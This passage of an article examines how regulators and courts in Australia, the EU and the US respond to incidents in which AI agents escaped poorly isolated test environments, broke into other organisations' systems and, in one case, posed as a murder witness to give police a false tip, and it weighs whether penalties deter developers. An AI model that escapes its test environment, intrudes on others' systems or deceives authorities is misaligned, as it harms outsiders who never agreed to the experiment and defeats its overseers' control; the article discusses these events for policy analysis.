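In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One would create an offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company develops a model that behaves harmfully and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended the agent to break in. The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and make incident reporting mandatory, through legislation due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator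 after OpenAI breach*.

### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a model's provider under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

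The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents involving the escaped agents had occurred and which had affected Europe, and it received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

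### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in a summary of its legal analysis, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, this exclusion is meant to avoid undermining research and development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July intrusion mainly to an "internal-only research model", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies.

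A Commission official offered a different reading in October. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts legal disputes over this broad interpretation. The interpretation protects outsiders who never agreed to take part in an experiment. But if the rules apply only once a model escapes, they cannot require a company to build a secure test environment beforehand. If two companies ran equally careless tests and only one model escaped, only that model's company would break the law.

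Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development. A penalty on this basis would address the decision to run a dangerous test in a poorly isolated environment, where it could prevent the most harm. The Commission would still have to explain why an exemption for testing does not apply. No court has ruled on either argument.

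These powers apply to the companies that provide the models, and the duties concern serious, large-scale risks. The Commission is therefore unlikely to fine anyone over the £40,000 that one customer's agent paid to the wrong supplier.

### Product liability from 9 December

Injured people can also seek compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. They still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is difficult when the manufacturer holds all the evidence.

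The directive makes proof easier in two ways. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it will need good records to do so, which gives manufacturers some reason to keep more detailed logs.

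But the directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not businesses for financial losses. If an agent destroyed someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim. The company that lost £40,000 would not, nor would PocketOS, which lost its production database. Both companies would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with evidence in other claims, but withdrew it in February 2025. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that it has no successor.

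In the United States, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

### Is the threat of punishment enough?

Supporters of punishment argue that a regulator does not need to specify a check before every action, because a company knows its own software far better than any official. If the company expects to pay for the damage, it will look for the cheapest check that works. Punishment can also cover failures that nobody thought to prohibit, such as an AI posing as a witness to a murder.

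Some evidence suggests that companies respond to bad incidents. Anthropic built its classifier for blocking escape attempts, and reviewed its recent evaluations for flaws in their isolation, before any authority had fined it, but after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents of April to July don't show whether EU fines deter companies, because the Commission could not impose them until August.

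The argument depends on how often someone discovers the harm and traces it to the company. Suppose a check costs £50,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a £1 million loss to other people from 12% to 2%. It prevents an expected loss of £100,000 a year, so it is worth building. If the company always had to pay the full loss, it would build the check. But if victims identify the company in only a quarter of cases, the check saves it £25,000 a year in expected compensation, and leaving it out is cheaper.

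In general, a company that cares only about its own costs builds the check if

q × p × F > c

where q is the reduction in the chance of harm, p the probability that someone traces the harm to the company, F the amount it then pays, and c the cost of the check. With these numbers, F would have to exceed £2 million, or twice the harm.

Legislators can raise the penalty to make up for poor detection, but a company with £1 million in assets cannot pay a £2 million fine. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, builds this limit into a mathematical model of contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its human oversight fails. Such a promise is credible only up to the capital a claimant can reach, and losing insurance cover can lower that amount. Bauer's numbers are illustrative, but the limit is well established in economics. Large AI developers can afford large fines, so the limit matters more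 for the thousands of smaller companies that deploy agents.

Companies may fail to take precautions even when detection is certain. Knight Capital had no automatic limit on its total exposure, although it would bear any trading losses itself and nobody would need to trace them. Companies can underestimate a risk or assume that an existing check will cover it.

Slow detection weakens the incentive and also allows more harm. The test that produced the false tip to the police was not shut down until 72 days later, and it could have produced others in that time. A later payment may compensate the victim of an irreversible harm, but it cannot undo a leak or a death. The threat of punishment can still prevent such harms if it leads a company to build a check in advance. But when the threat fails, the damage is permanent, so it seems unwise to rely on the threat alone for actions that could cause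 irreversible harm.

Punishment can also discourage companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and without that search Australia might never have known about it. A company that expects a heavy fine for whatever it finds has a reason to keep fewer records and review them less often. Australia is trying to address this by planning rules under which companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

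Authorities can also penalise a missing check without waiting for harm, as the SEC can under its rule for brokers. The proposed Australian offence would apply only after a model had behaved harmfully, but the outcome would depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable steps beforehand. An accused developer would want records showing that its checks were working at the time.
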